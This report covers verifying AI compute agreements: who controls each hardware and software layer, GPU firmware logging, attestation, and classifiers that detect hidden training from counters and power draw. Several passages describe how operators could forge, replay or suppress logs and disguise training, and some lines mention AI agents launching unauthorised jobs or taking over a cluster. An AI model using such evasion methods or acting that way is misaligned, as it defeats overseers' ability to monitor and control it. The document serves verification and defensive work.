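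Bypassing the log file is just as easy. An engineer can log in to the server and submit a training job from the command line, and an agent can write a short script that does the same. Neither job would appear in the file. James P. Anderson Co. reported in 1980 that programmers who could reach a database's files directly often left no trace in the application's own log.

Inspection would have to cover more than the code that writes each line, which might fit on one page. The output also depends on the rest of the agent software and on Linux, whose kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to inspect. The log also fails the test of independent control outright, because the operator controls all of this software.

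*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers how to test a company's claim that its logs are complete and tamper-proof. An auditor would check the log's signatures and its chain of entries against a checkpoint that another party holds, and compare the log with a second record that the agent does not write. Even then, according to the paper, the auditor could not establish that the log was tamper-proof or account for events missing from the second record.

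In the optimizer test, the second record could come from the job scheduler. If the scheduler listed 15 jobs and the agent software listed 12, the operator would have to explain the other three. Comparing the records would catch a careless operator, or an agent that had launched jobs on its own initiative. A determined operator that also administered the scheduler would delete the three entries.

A verifier should treat the five questions as warnings rather than absolute rules, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their design principles. The application log does badly on four of the five, but a verifier should still want it because it contains specific statements that other evidence can contradict.

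## Finding out who controls each layer

The agent log was easy to judge because the developer ran all the software behind it. Lower layers usually involve more companies. For a single server, Nvidia may have designed the chip, a property firm may own the building, a contractor may supply the technicians and the developer may have installed the operating system. Any of these companies might be able to falsify some of the data, so a designer should find out what each one can do before choosing where to log.

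### Four questions about each layer

The most obvious question is who holds the administrator credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone change a system's settings. Ownership doesn't reliably show this, because a company can own a server and give its tenant the only administrator account.

The designer should also ask who signs the firmware. A modern accelerator loads its built-in software only if it carries a cryptographic signature from the chip's maker. A developer or cloud provider therefore can't write its own firmware to make an Nvidia GPU undercount its work, but Nvidia could. Google and Amazon design some of the chips they rent out (Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), so the cloud provider presumably signs the firmware for those chips.

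Physical access matters because a technician can move a cable or swap a network card without knowing any password. In a shared building, the landlord's staff may also have access. Lawfare suggests that regulators set standards for who may enter data centers with sensitive AI projects, how companies screen staff and how they vet incoming hardware. It also reports that the US Commerce Department drafted a restriction on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026. An American data center may therefore contain Chinese-made equipment, so the makers of that equipment belong on the list as well.

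Finally, the designer should identify which governments could give orders to these companies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host country may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. The power to alter operations is more dangerous for logging, because a government could use it to change what a company records. An American company with a data center in the United Arab Emirates would have to obey two governments, so the designer should list both.

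### Three ways to house the same experiment

Take one of the 12 jobs in the optimizer test, which runs on 64 accelerators in eight servers.

Suppose first that the developer rents virtual machines. The provider's hypervisor runs underneath them, so the provider can record which virtual machines ran on which servers, when they started and how much network traffic they sent. The provider could also read their memory, unless the processor encrypts it. In practice, providers design their services so that they can't normally inspect customers' code or data, and they would lose customers if they started doing so. The developer installs the operating system inside each virtual machine and all the software that runs on it.

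Many AI developers rent whole servers without a hypervisor (bare metal), so the provider has no software between the hardware and the developer's operating system. The provider usually still controls the BMCs and the network switches. It can log that each of the eight servers drew 8.2 kilowatts for five hours and how much data passed between them, but it can't list the programs that ran. Detailed accelerator readings generally come through driver software in the operating system, so to get them the provider needs either the developer's cooperation or a separate route through the management hardware.

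If the developer owns and runs the data center, there is no cloud provider to log activity. The chip's maker still signs the firmware, and the electricity company still meters the building. The meter is of little use for small experiments, because eight servers together draw about 66 kilowatts, less than 0.1% of a 100-megawatt building's load.

| Layer | Rented virtual machines | Rented whole servers | Developer's own data center |
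|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Provider for power and hours, developer for detailed counters | Same | Developer |
| BMC and DPU | Provider | Usually the provider | Developer or its contractor |
| Network cables and switches | Provider | Provider | Developer or its contractor |
| Hypervisor and operating system | Provider runs the hypervisor, developer runs the operating system inside | Developer | Developer |
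| Job scheduler | Developer, unless it rents this as a service | Same | Developer |
| Inference gateway | Developer, except for sales through a provider's own service | Same | Developer |
| Agent orchestration | Developer | Developer | Developer |

*Who can log each layer without anyone else's help, in a typical case*

The bottom rows are nearly the same in every column. The developer normally writes the records that describe an experiment's purpose, wherever the chips are.

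Sales to customers are a partial exception. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which bill the customers themselves. If Anthropic passed off internal research as marketplace traffic, the cloud companies' bills would not match the claimed traffic. Anthropic could still disguise the research as sales outside the marketplaces, where no cloud company bills the customer.

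### What cloud providers already know

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known plan for using cloud providers as witnesses. It compares them to banks, which keep records on customers and report suspicious payments, and proposes four roles for providers.

As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues think current defenses work against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against a state's hackers. As record keepers, providers would store information about customers and their computing use, which they largely do already. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims, for example that a customer ran several small training jobs rather than one big one. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who broke the rules. Providers can easily cut off an account, but according to Heim and colleagues, they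 currently can't block one particular model unless they can see the customer's code or data.

They also went through providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what data was available.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer fake or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
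| A cluster's power draw and network use | Yes, for maintenance | Sometimes, probably by running more slowly |
| Activity of the accelerators in each server | Some do | Sometimes, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect them |

The hours a customer rents are the hardest data to fake, and Heim and colleagues sensibly use the total to set an upper limit on the size of any single workload. This limit helps identify companies that could be training a giant model. It does little to identify automated research, because a customer with 10,000 accelerators has 240,000 accelerator-hours available every day, and the whole optimizer test needs 3,840. Most of the evidence that would distinguish the test from permitted work is in the last row, which providers don't collect.

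Part of the plan nearly became law. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) gives the initial threshold as 10²⁶ operations. Commerce published a draft in early 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation left in place an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term, which also called for customer identification.

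Even if the rule had been finished, it would have been of limited use to an agreement. It covered only foreign customers, so Microsoft would have had nothing to report about OpenAI. Its threshold is also about 18,000 times larger than the agent's 12 jobs combined. Identifying customers would still help, because it would make it harder for a developer to rent extra chips through a shell company and leave them out of its accounts. A verifier would also need domestic customers to be identified, an extension Heim and colleagues recommended in 2024.

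### Who runs the leading developers' data centers

Anthropic has published a great deal about its computing because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its prospectus, it rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The SpaceX deals are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. SpaceX also builds its own models, and it says in its filing that it has enough capacity to train and run them while serving its tenants (WIRED, *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*). So a competitor controls the lower layers of some of Anthropic's computing.

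Anthropic is also moving toward dedicated data centers, in a program called Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips and puts them in buildings that other companies operate on its behalf, and the first one opened this year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. In these buildings, Anthropic probably administers the servers, while a contractor's staff work near them every day and another company owns the chips. A verifier would have to ask who holds the BMC passwords, since it could be either Anthropic or the contractor.

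Public filings won't settle who controls each layer, because they don't even list all the big deals separately. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals.

OpenAI's position is broadly similar. It relied on Microsoft for years, and in 2025 it announced large deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. According to Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, it filed a prospectus in June 2026, but confidentially. Google, by contrast, trains its models in data centers that it runs itself. Meta also supplied most of its own computing when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. They wanted their rules to cover such companies too, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling its work internal. Google's cloud staff would then have to keep records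 on Google's AI researchers, though both groups work for the same chief executive.

The largest Chinese developers appear to run their own data centers, as Google does, rather than rent computing power, as Anthropic does. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all build models, and Heim and colleagues listed all three among the most notable hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, said in 2024 that its engineers had built their own cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips. Smaller Chinese developers may well rent. But if the leading ones still run their own data centers, an agreement that relied on cloud providers for evidence would reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones.

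### Does it help if two companies have to lie?

When a developer does rent its servers, the provider's records are useful because the two companies would have to cooperate to falsify the record. Suppose the developer deleted three of the agent's training jobs from the scheduler's log. The provider's BMCs would still have recorded the roughly 980 kilowatt-hours the jobs used, so the developer would have to persuade the provider to change those readings to hide the jobs completely. This check depends on power and network records, because the provider's bills would not expose the deletion if the developer had rented the servers for years at a fixed price.

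Split control is also a good defense against AI agents. If agents took over rented servers, as OpenAI's agents did with one of the company's own clusters in July, they would still have to break into the provider's systems separately to reach its logs.

It helps much less against false labels. The developer could label the three jobs as customer service work instead of deleting them. The power readings would then match the log, and the provider would have no reason to object.

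The two companies may not be independent either. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.7%. It adds that Amazon could reach almost 24% by converting the rest of its loans into shares. Several suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, also agreed to buy stock in a sale worth $26 billion. Some of these suppliers design Anthropic's chips and others house them. Microsoft also gets a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to Mawson.

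These stakes don't let the suppliers run Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the voting power. But a supplier with billions of dollars invested in a developer would lose money by exposing it. In most countries, an auditor with a 14% stake in its client would soon be disqualified for this kind of conflict of interest.

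The same suppliers also compete with Anthropic. The prospectus warns that cloud companies may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and use it against the company, Forlini reports. A rival might be glad to catch Anthropic breaking a rule, and might even exaggerate, but it would have good reason to keep quiet if it was breaking the same rule. A verifier should therefore treat a provider's records as evidence from an interested party and ask for the raw readings rather than a summary.

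Spreading work over several providers weakens the check further. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads across clouds and four families of chips, mainly to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. In the optimizer test, the agent's 400 model calls might run on Google's TPUs while the 12 training jobs ran on Nvidia chips at SpaceX. Google would see some inference and SpaceX would see some training, but neither could tell that both were part of the same test.

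Heim and Egan call the deliberate version of this "structuring", after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. They suggest that providers share information about customers who are approaching a threshold. Private set intersection lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. This would reveal that a customer was using a lot of computing at both companies. Linking one agent's calls to one set of jobs would take much more detailed sharing, which competing providers may resist or antitrust law may restrict.

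### When a whole country is the operator

All of this assumes that the companies decide for themselves whether to cheat. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead treats a government and all its domestic companies as a single party that may be cheating. It also assumes that the verifier may be trying to steal the secrets of the data center it inspects.

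Under this threat model, most of the parties no longer count as independent. To a Chinese verifier, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia would all be parts of one American operator. Nvidia's signature on a GPU's firmware would prove only that Nvidia had approved it, and Nvidia might be following orders. An American verifier could say the same about a Huawei chip in an Alibaba data center. MIRI's paper therefore treats every digital chip as untrusted, even after an inspection, unless the party relying on the chip made it domestically.

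Between rival states, this seems right as a basis for design, because the verifier can't observe whether the companies are resisting their government or obeying it, and that could change after an election. It may still sound paranoid, given how often American AI companies quarrel with each other and with their government.

Split control still has some value even then. MIRI's paper assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so anything that raises the chance of exposure helps to deter it. Involving a second company means more people know about the scheme. To use invented numbers, if each insider independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure would be 18% with 20 insiders and 45% with 60. But a state that could use AI agents to falsify the records might not need many people, so a designer shouldn't count on leaks for more than a little extra deterrence.

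Two lists of who controls each layer are useful. The first treats every company as separate and shows which layers would expose a developer that cheats alone or loses control of its agents. The second counts as one party all the companies that one government could direct. If a data center is in the operator's own country and full of domestic equipment, the second list will usually contain only one party. The verifier can then add an independent party only by installing its own recorders and watching who goes near them, as MIRI's paper proposes.

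When a Chinese developer rents chips from an American cloud provider, the Chinese government does not directly control the provider's logs, so an American verifier could reasonably rely on them. As of late 2023, American export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud, according to Heim and Egan. China would have no equivalent view of American developers unless they rented from Chinese clouds. A developer that wanted to break the agreement could also do the forbidden work in its own country.

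## Logging in the accelerator's firmware

The lowest level at which to log an experiment is the chip that runs it. The chip's maker has to sign the firmware, so a developer acting alone would find it hard to falsify a log that the firmware kept. Accelerators already measure a great deal about themselves, but they pass the measurements to software that the operator controls, and that software writes the log.

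### What the chip measures

Monitoring programs get data from Nvidia's GPUs through a library called NVML. According to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*, programs can query utilization, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and the processes using the chip. The command-line tool nvidia-smi can also show the firmware version. Nvidia's *Change Log* lists a newer function that retrieves past readings from NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

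Since the H100's generation, the chips have also kept running totals of how busy their cores are. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that these totals include every burst of work, however rarely a program reads them. Even if a log took only one reading a minute, an agent could not hide a 20-second experiment between two readings. However, programs can't retrieve the raw totals, only figures calculated from them.

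### From the sensor to the log

Suppose chip 417 draws 655 watts during the optimizer test. The reading passes through five stages.

1. A sensor on the chip measures the power.
2. The GPU System Processor, a small processor on the same chip, collects the reading. (AMD's chips have a similar part, according to *NVIDIA GPU System Processor*.)
3. The driver, which runs in the server's operating system, requests the reading and receives it.
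4. NVML passes it to a monitoring program.
5. The program writes it to a log or sends it elsewhere.

The first two stages are fairly safe from the operator. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* shows that the small processor's firmware is a file on the server's disk, but the chip checks Nvidia's signature before running it. From the third stage onward, anyone with administrator rights on the server can change the number. They could alter the driver so that chip 417 appeared to draw 90 watts, as if it were idle. A developer who rents whole servers has those rights.

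An administrator can also change some of what the chip stores. Arch Linux's copy of the nvidia-smi manual lists an option that resets the count of memory errors. Technicians need this option for maintenance, and memory errors matter little to a verifier, but it shows that a host can easily wipe a counter that nobody designed as evidence.

A sealed log is one that the chip itself protects, so that even the server's administrator cannot alter or drop an entry unnoticed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The H100 came out in 2022, so it is worth checking whether Nvidia's newer products have fixed this.

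### What Nvidia sells in 2026

The closest product to firmware logging is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia has now made generally available. A program that the customer installs on each server streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks the firmware. The chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements, which Nvidia compares with the expected values daily or on demand.

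As Nvidia describes the service, the signature covers the firmware measurements but not the power or utilization readings. A program on the operator's server collects those readings, so Nvidia's cloud could receive a false figure of 90 watts along with genuine proof that chip 417 was running the correct firmware. The statement by Monfared and colleagues therefore still seems right about the readings, though newer chips give better evidence of which firmware they run.

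Fleet Intelligence would still help a verifier a little. An operator could not alter readings that Nvidia already held, so it would have to falsify them in real time. But the service is optional, and when Nvidia announced it, the company stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. An agreement would have to make the service compulsory, and Nvidia might be reluctant to explain that to its customers.

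### Why confidential computing doesn't solve it

Confidential computing may help protect the readings, but it also reduces how many are available to log. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU, so that the cloud provider can neither read nor alter the customer's work. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the full confidential mode switches off the detailed performance counters, because a snoop could use them to infer what the chip was doing. It also limits the management controller to anonymous information about the card's health.

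A developer mode turns the counters back on, but according to release notes from Nvidia (2025), a GPU started in that mode fails attestation. A chip can therefore prove its state to a verifier or provide detailed counters, but not both at once. This looks like a design decision that Nvidia could change. For example, the chip could encrypt its counters so that only the verifier could read them, although the operator might object to that too.

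Confidential computing is also a poor fit here because it protects the customer from the cloud provider, and under an agreement the customer may have a violation to hide. The customer controls the software inside the virtual machine, including the GPU's driver.

A verifier could instead require the operator to run an agreed virtual machine that already contains the driver and a monitoring program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, the GPU signs a report about itself, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass. An operator who altered the driver would change the measurement. This is probably the best way to get readings from existing chips, even without the detailed counters.

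Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, so it doesn't cover whatever the machine loads later. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe work by the company EQTY Lab to address this by also signing code and data loaded after startup. They also point out that a developer could do the forbidden work with software outside the scheme.

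Physical attacks are a bigger problem. Nvidia says the mode is not meant to resist sophisticated ones, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke it cheaply. This weakness may be tolerable under a domestic law, but here the operator owns the building and can work on the chips for hours at a time.

The technology can now protect larger groups of GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still considered it better suited to single GPUs than to whole training runs. Nvidia now supports up to eight Blackwell GPUs together and says that its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72. The 64 chips in one of the agent's training jobs would need eight separate protected groups on Blackwell but would fit in one Rubin rack. In Nvidia's own tests of inference, the protection reduced throughput by only 1% to 7.5%. Training across many servers may slow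 down more, because as of late 2025 the protected mode did not let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, according to an Nvidia operations guide (2025).

### What a trustworthy reading needs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could authenticate its own measurements. The paper defines a hardware-enabled mechanism as a function built into AI hardware to serve a policy goal. Some of these mechanisms would limit how many chips can work together or stop a chip from running without a license. Logging needs only the least restrictive kind, a meter whose readings the chip signs.

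The meter sits in a part of the chip that the host can't reach, and counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip signs each measurement with a private key, much as in attestation, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key it received in advance. If an altered driver changed a reading from 655 watts to 90, the signature would no longer match.

But a signature doesn't prevent reuse. An operator could save signed readings from a quiet night and submit them again in place of a busy night's. Each entry therefore needs a number higher than the last, and the chip should regularly include a fresh random number from the verifier, as in attestation. Nvidia's confidential mode similarly has the processor and GPU count the messages between them, so a copied message fails when somebody sends it again. A log's count would also have to survive a loss of power, or the operator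 could restart the numbering by switching the chip off.

These logs would take little storage. One signed entry per chip per minute would produce 230,400 entries for the agent's 12 training jobs, or about 92 megabytes at 400 bytes per entry.

The software that collects the entries could then lose some but not forge any, and gaps in the numbering would show that entries were missing. The software would still need attestation if it summarized the entries before the verifier saw them. Operators may well insist on summaries, since minute-by-minute readings could reveal something about how they train their models.

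### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" beside or inside the accelerator would read its measurements, check them against agreed rules and issue a signed certificate. The certificate would show the verifier that the work met the rules without revealing the model or data. The parties could update the rules later if enough of them approved.

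A secure enclosure would protect all this from physical tampering by technicians. If the system also enforces rules, the enclosure has to disable the chip when somebody breaks in, and O'Gara and colleagues mention coating the chip with a thin layer of nanothermite, an explosive-like material. A system that only keeps a log needs less protection. Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for verification that tampering with many devices leaves visible traces.

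They wanted the system ready by 2027, which now looks out of reach for new chips. They estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

A firmware update could arrive much sooner. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and some of them run the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything on the chip, including its memory. Petrie and Aarne think such cores are especially promising because it is hard to tamper with signals that stay on one chip. But Nvidia would have to write and sign the update, and outsiders would struggle to audit it on a proprietary chip. An attacker might also bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage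 at the right moment during startup, unless the chip has defenses against this.

### Chips that rivals don't trust

A perfect sealed log could satisfy an American verifier checking Nvidia chips in China, if physical tampering could be ruled out. It would not satisfy a Chinese verifier checking the same kind of chips in Texas, because Nvidia might be following American orders.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden alteration, so it avoids relying on chips that both sides trust and gets most of its evidence from devices on the network cables. O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden circuits become harder to find as chips become more complex.

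Petrie and Aarne suggest two partial solutions. The guarantee processor's design could be public, so that inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and check them against it. Alternatively, three manufacturers could each supply a processor, and the processors could vote. Both ideas are plausible for a small, simple processor but much less so for an entire GPU, and the guarantee processor would still need accurate measurements from the GPU.

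Verification doesn't have to rely on the chips alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes on-chip features as one of six largely independent layers of verification, along with network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. It acknowledges that untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for the chip layer, but a cheat would have to make the chips' false readings agree with the evidence from the other layers.

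This reply is convincing for large violations, because electricity meters would soon contradict firmware that made 10,000 busy chips look idle. It is less convincing for the optimizer test. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, but the activity of 64 chips over five hours could be smaller than the error in many outside measurements. A verifier would most need the chip's own precise log for small experiments, when it would also be least able to check that log.

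Monfared and colleagues tried a way of testing a chip that doesn't rely on its counters. A challenger sends the GPU a new puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, then checks the answer and how long it took. A chip that is secretly running another job should answer late. The researchers call the results indicators rather than proofs. The puzzles also use power and computing time, and an operator could pause the hidden job whenever one arrived, though frequent puzzles would then slow that job significantly.

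### Faults that would show in the log

If the entries were signed and numbered, many kinds of interference would leave marks. So would ordinary breakdowns.

| What the verifier finds | Possible cheating | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry numbers | The operator dropped entries about a hidden job | A server crashed or lost its connection |
| Identical readings for several minutes | Somebody fed the meter a recording | A sensor stuck |
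| A count or clock that jumps backward | Somebody reset the chip to erase its history | A clock failed |
| A changed firmware measurement | Somebody loaded altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw | The operator installed a routine update and forgot to declare it |
| High power but hardly any recorded activity | Somebody suppressed the activity counter | A sensor needs calibrating |

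Firmware that falsified the log consistently from the day it was installed would show none of these signs, which is another reason to compare the log with measurements from outside the chip.

A verifier can't treat every fault as a violation. With 100,000 chips and one entry a minute, a data center would produce 144 million log entries a day. If accidents spoiled one in a million, the verifier would have 144 anomalies to explain every day. According to MIRI's paper, an agreement would collapse if each bug counted as cheating, but deterrence would weaken if the operator could blame everything on bugs. The paper recommends testing the system first to learn which false alarms are normal, and agreeing in advance how an investigation would escalate. Accidental faults should mostly be scattered around the building. If gaps in the log kept appearing in the same eight servers for five hours at a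 time, the operator would need to explain them.

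## Working out what ran from power draw and chip counters

Suppose chip 417's log is accurate, and the chip really did draw 655 watts at the recorded time. The verifier still has to work out what the chip was doing, using only watts, temperatures and memory totals. In 2026 researchers became fairly good at one version of this problem, telling training from inference.

### Why training leaves a trace

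A model processes text in a forward pass, in which data travels through the model from input to output. Training also starts with a forward pass, then adds a backward pass, which works back through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion weights needs about 20 billion operations per token for the forward pass and another 40 billion for the backward pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, and roughly three times as much energy.

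At every training step, chips that train a model together exchange gradients, the numbers used to determine which way to adjust each weight. Their power draw therefore tends to rise and fall regularly, like their network traffic.

The threefold difference is hard to use because a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip running inference at full speed processes more text than one training at full speed, but the two may draw similar power. The ratio of computation to memory traffic doesn't reliably separate them either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 awkward cases of inference on an H100, and 101 of them had the same ratio as training. A classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

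### A classifier that uses nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari built a program to work out what a chip was running, using readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide. Once a second, it read nine counters: how busy the cores were, how busy the memory was, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the chip's connection to the rest of the server. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain no code, weights or training data.

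The researchers made 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell data center chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other activities such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling.

Software cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as average power and whether power rose and fell on a regular cycle. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. In the version meant for real use, one forest classifies each window as AI work or not, and a second classifies the AI work as training or not. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory,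 so an operator can't disguise training just by running it at the wattage of a typical inference job.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The classifier also worked on GPU models it hadn't been trained on, which is encouraging for an agreement that has to last longer than one generation of chips. When the researchers trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on undisguised work from the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time, whichever model they left out.

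None of the experiments used more than one server or eight GPUs, while each of the agent's jobs in the optimizer test uses 64 GPUs. All the chips were Nvidia's, so nobody knows how well the method would work on Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips. Rahman and Tajdari also list inference for many simultaneous users as a notable gap in their tests. That is the main activity of a commercial data center, so the false alarm rate there could be quite different from 3.06%.

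### When the operator disguises the training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. Of the 20 resulting families of disguise, some changed how hard or how steadily the chip worked, others mixed training with permitted work, and a few spread the training over several GPUs. New disguises often fooled the existing classifier, but once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

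A verifier may also face disguises that its classifier was not trained on. To test this, the researchers removed one family of disguises at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of how the classifier worked, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% for those designed with that knowledge. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better, probably because the operator also has to disguise the communication between the chips.

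The paper calls the case of a designer with inside knowledge "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. This looks more like the normal case between rival states. An operator would want to inspect any software the verifier could use to accuse it of breaking a treaty, and the verifier could hardly refuse. The figures to plan around are therefore 43% to 87%, at least until somebody runs more rounds. The verifier could still keep some things secret, such as which chips it will check and when.

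Extra sensors help too. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The GPU's readings tracked the plug's well for ordinary work. But several disguises made the computer's main processor work so hard that the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, instead of the usual 68 to 80. The plug, which anyone can buy, measured this extra power, which the GPU's counters couldn't show. Petrie and Aarne suggest using power to check other measurements.

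### What a 3% false-alarm rate means in practice

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how much training there is to find. Suppose 5% of 100,000 windows are training. The classifier catches 98.9% of those 5,000 windows, or 4,945. It also flags 3.06% of the other 95,000, or 2,907. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

4,945 / (4,945 + 2,907) = 63%.

The share falls quickly as training becomes rarer.

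| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 100,000 windows | False alarms per 100,000 windows | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 5% | 4,945 | 2,907 | 63% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but more than half of the windows were training. Under an inference-only agreement, a verifier would hope that few windows were training, as in the bottom rows of the table. A data center with 100,000 chips produces 100,000 windows every 30 seconds, so even a fully compliant one would set off about 3,060 false alarms in that time.

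The verifier could wait for several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms on one chip would occur only about 3 times in 100,000 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an inference job that resembles training one minute will usually still resemble it the next. The false alarms are likely to come from a limited number of odd jobs, so an inspector could investigate each job once.

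Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also gives a probability for each window, so a verifier can require a higher probability before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. The verifier can tolerate many misses when jobs are undisguised, because each of the agent's training jobs fills 38,400 windows (64 chips for five hours), and the verifier would notice the job even if the classifier missed half of them.

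### Measuring the current outside the chip

None of this works if the operator can alter the counters before the classifier reads them. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results depend on hardware protections that current chips lack. Another approach is to measure the chip's electricity supply instead of using its own sensors.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They sampled its signal 10 million times a second, while the chip's counters gave one reading a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other activities, such as sorting numbers and copying memory. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy,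 even for models it had not trained on.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so its current is quieter than during the forward and backward passes. The update is also the part of training that the agent in the optimizer test is trying to change, so optimizer B might produce a slightly different dip in the current than optimizer A. Gargiulo and Kulp did not try to tell optimizers apart.

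They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only between 48% and 88% under the hardest one. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that checks for the brief dip of an optimizer update. The 98% is weaker evidence about new disguises, because they wrote the rule after studying the hardest one.

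The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. That would seriously delay a training run that takes months on tens of thousands of chips, but it matters much less for the agent's experiments. A five-hour job would take about 7 to 16 hours, and a government that had decided to cheat would surely accept that delay.

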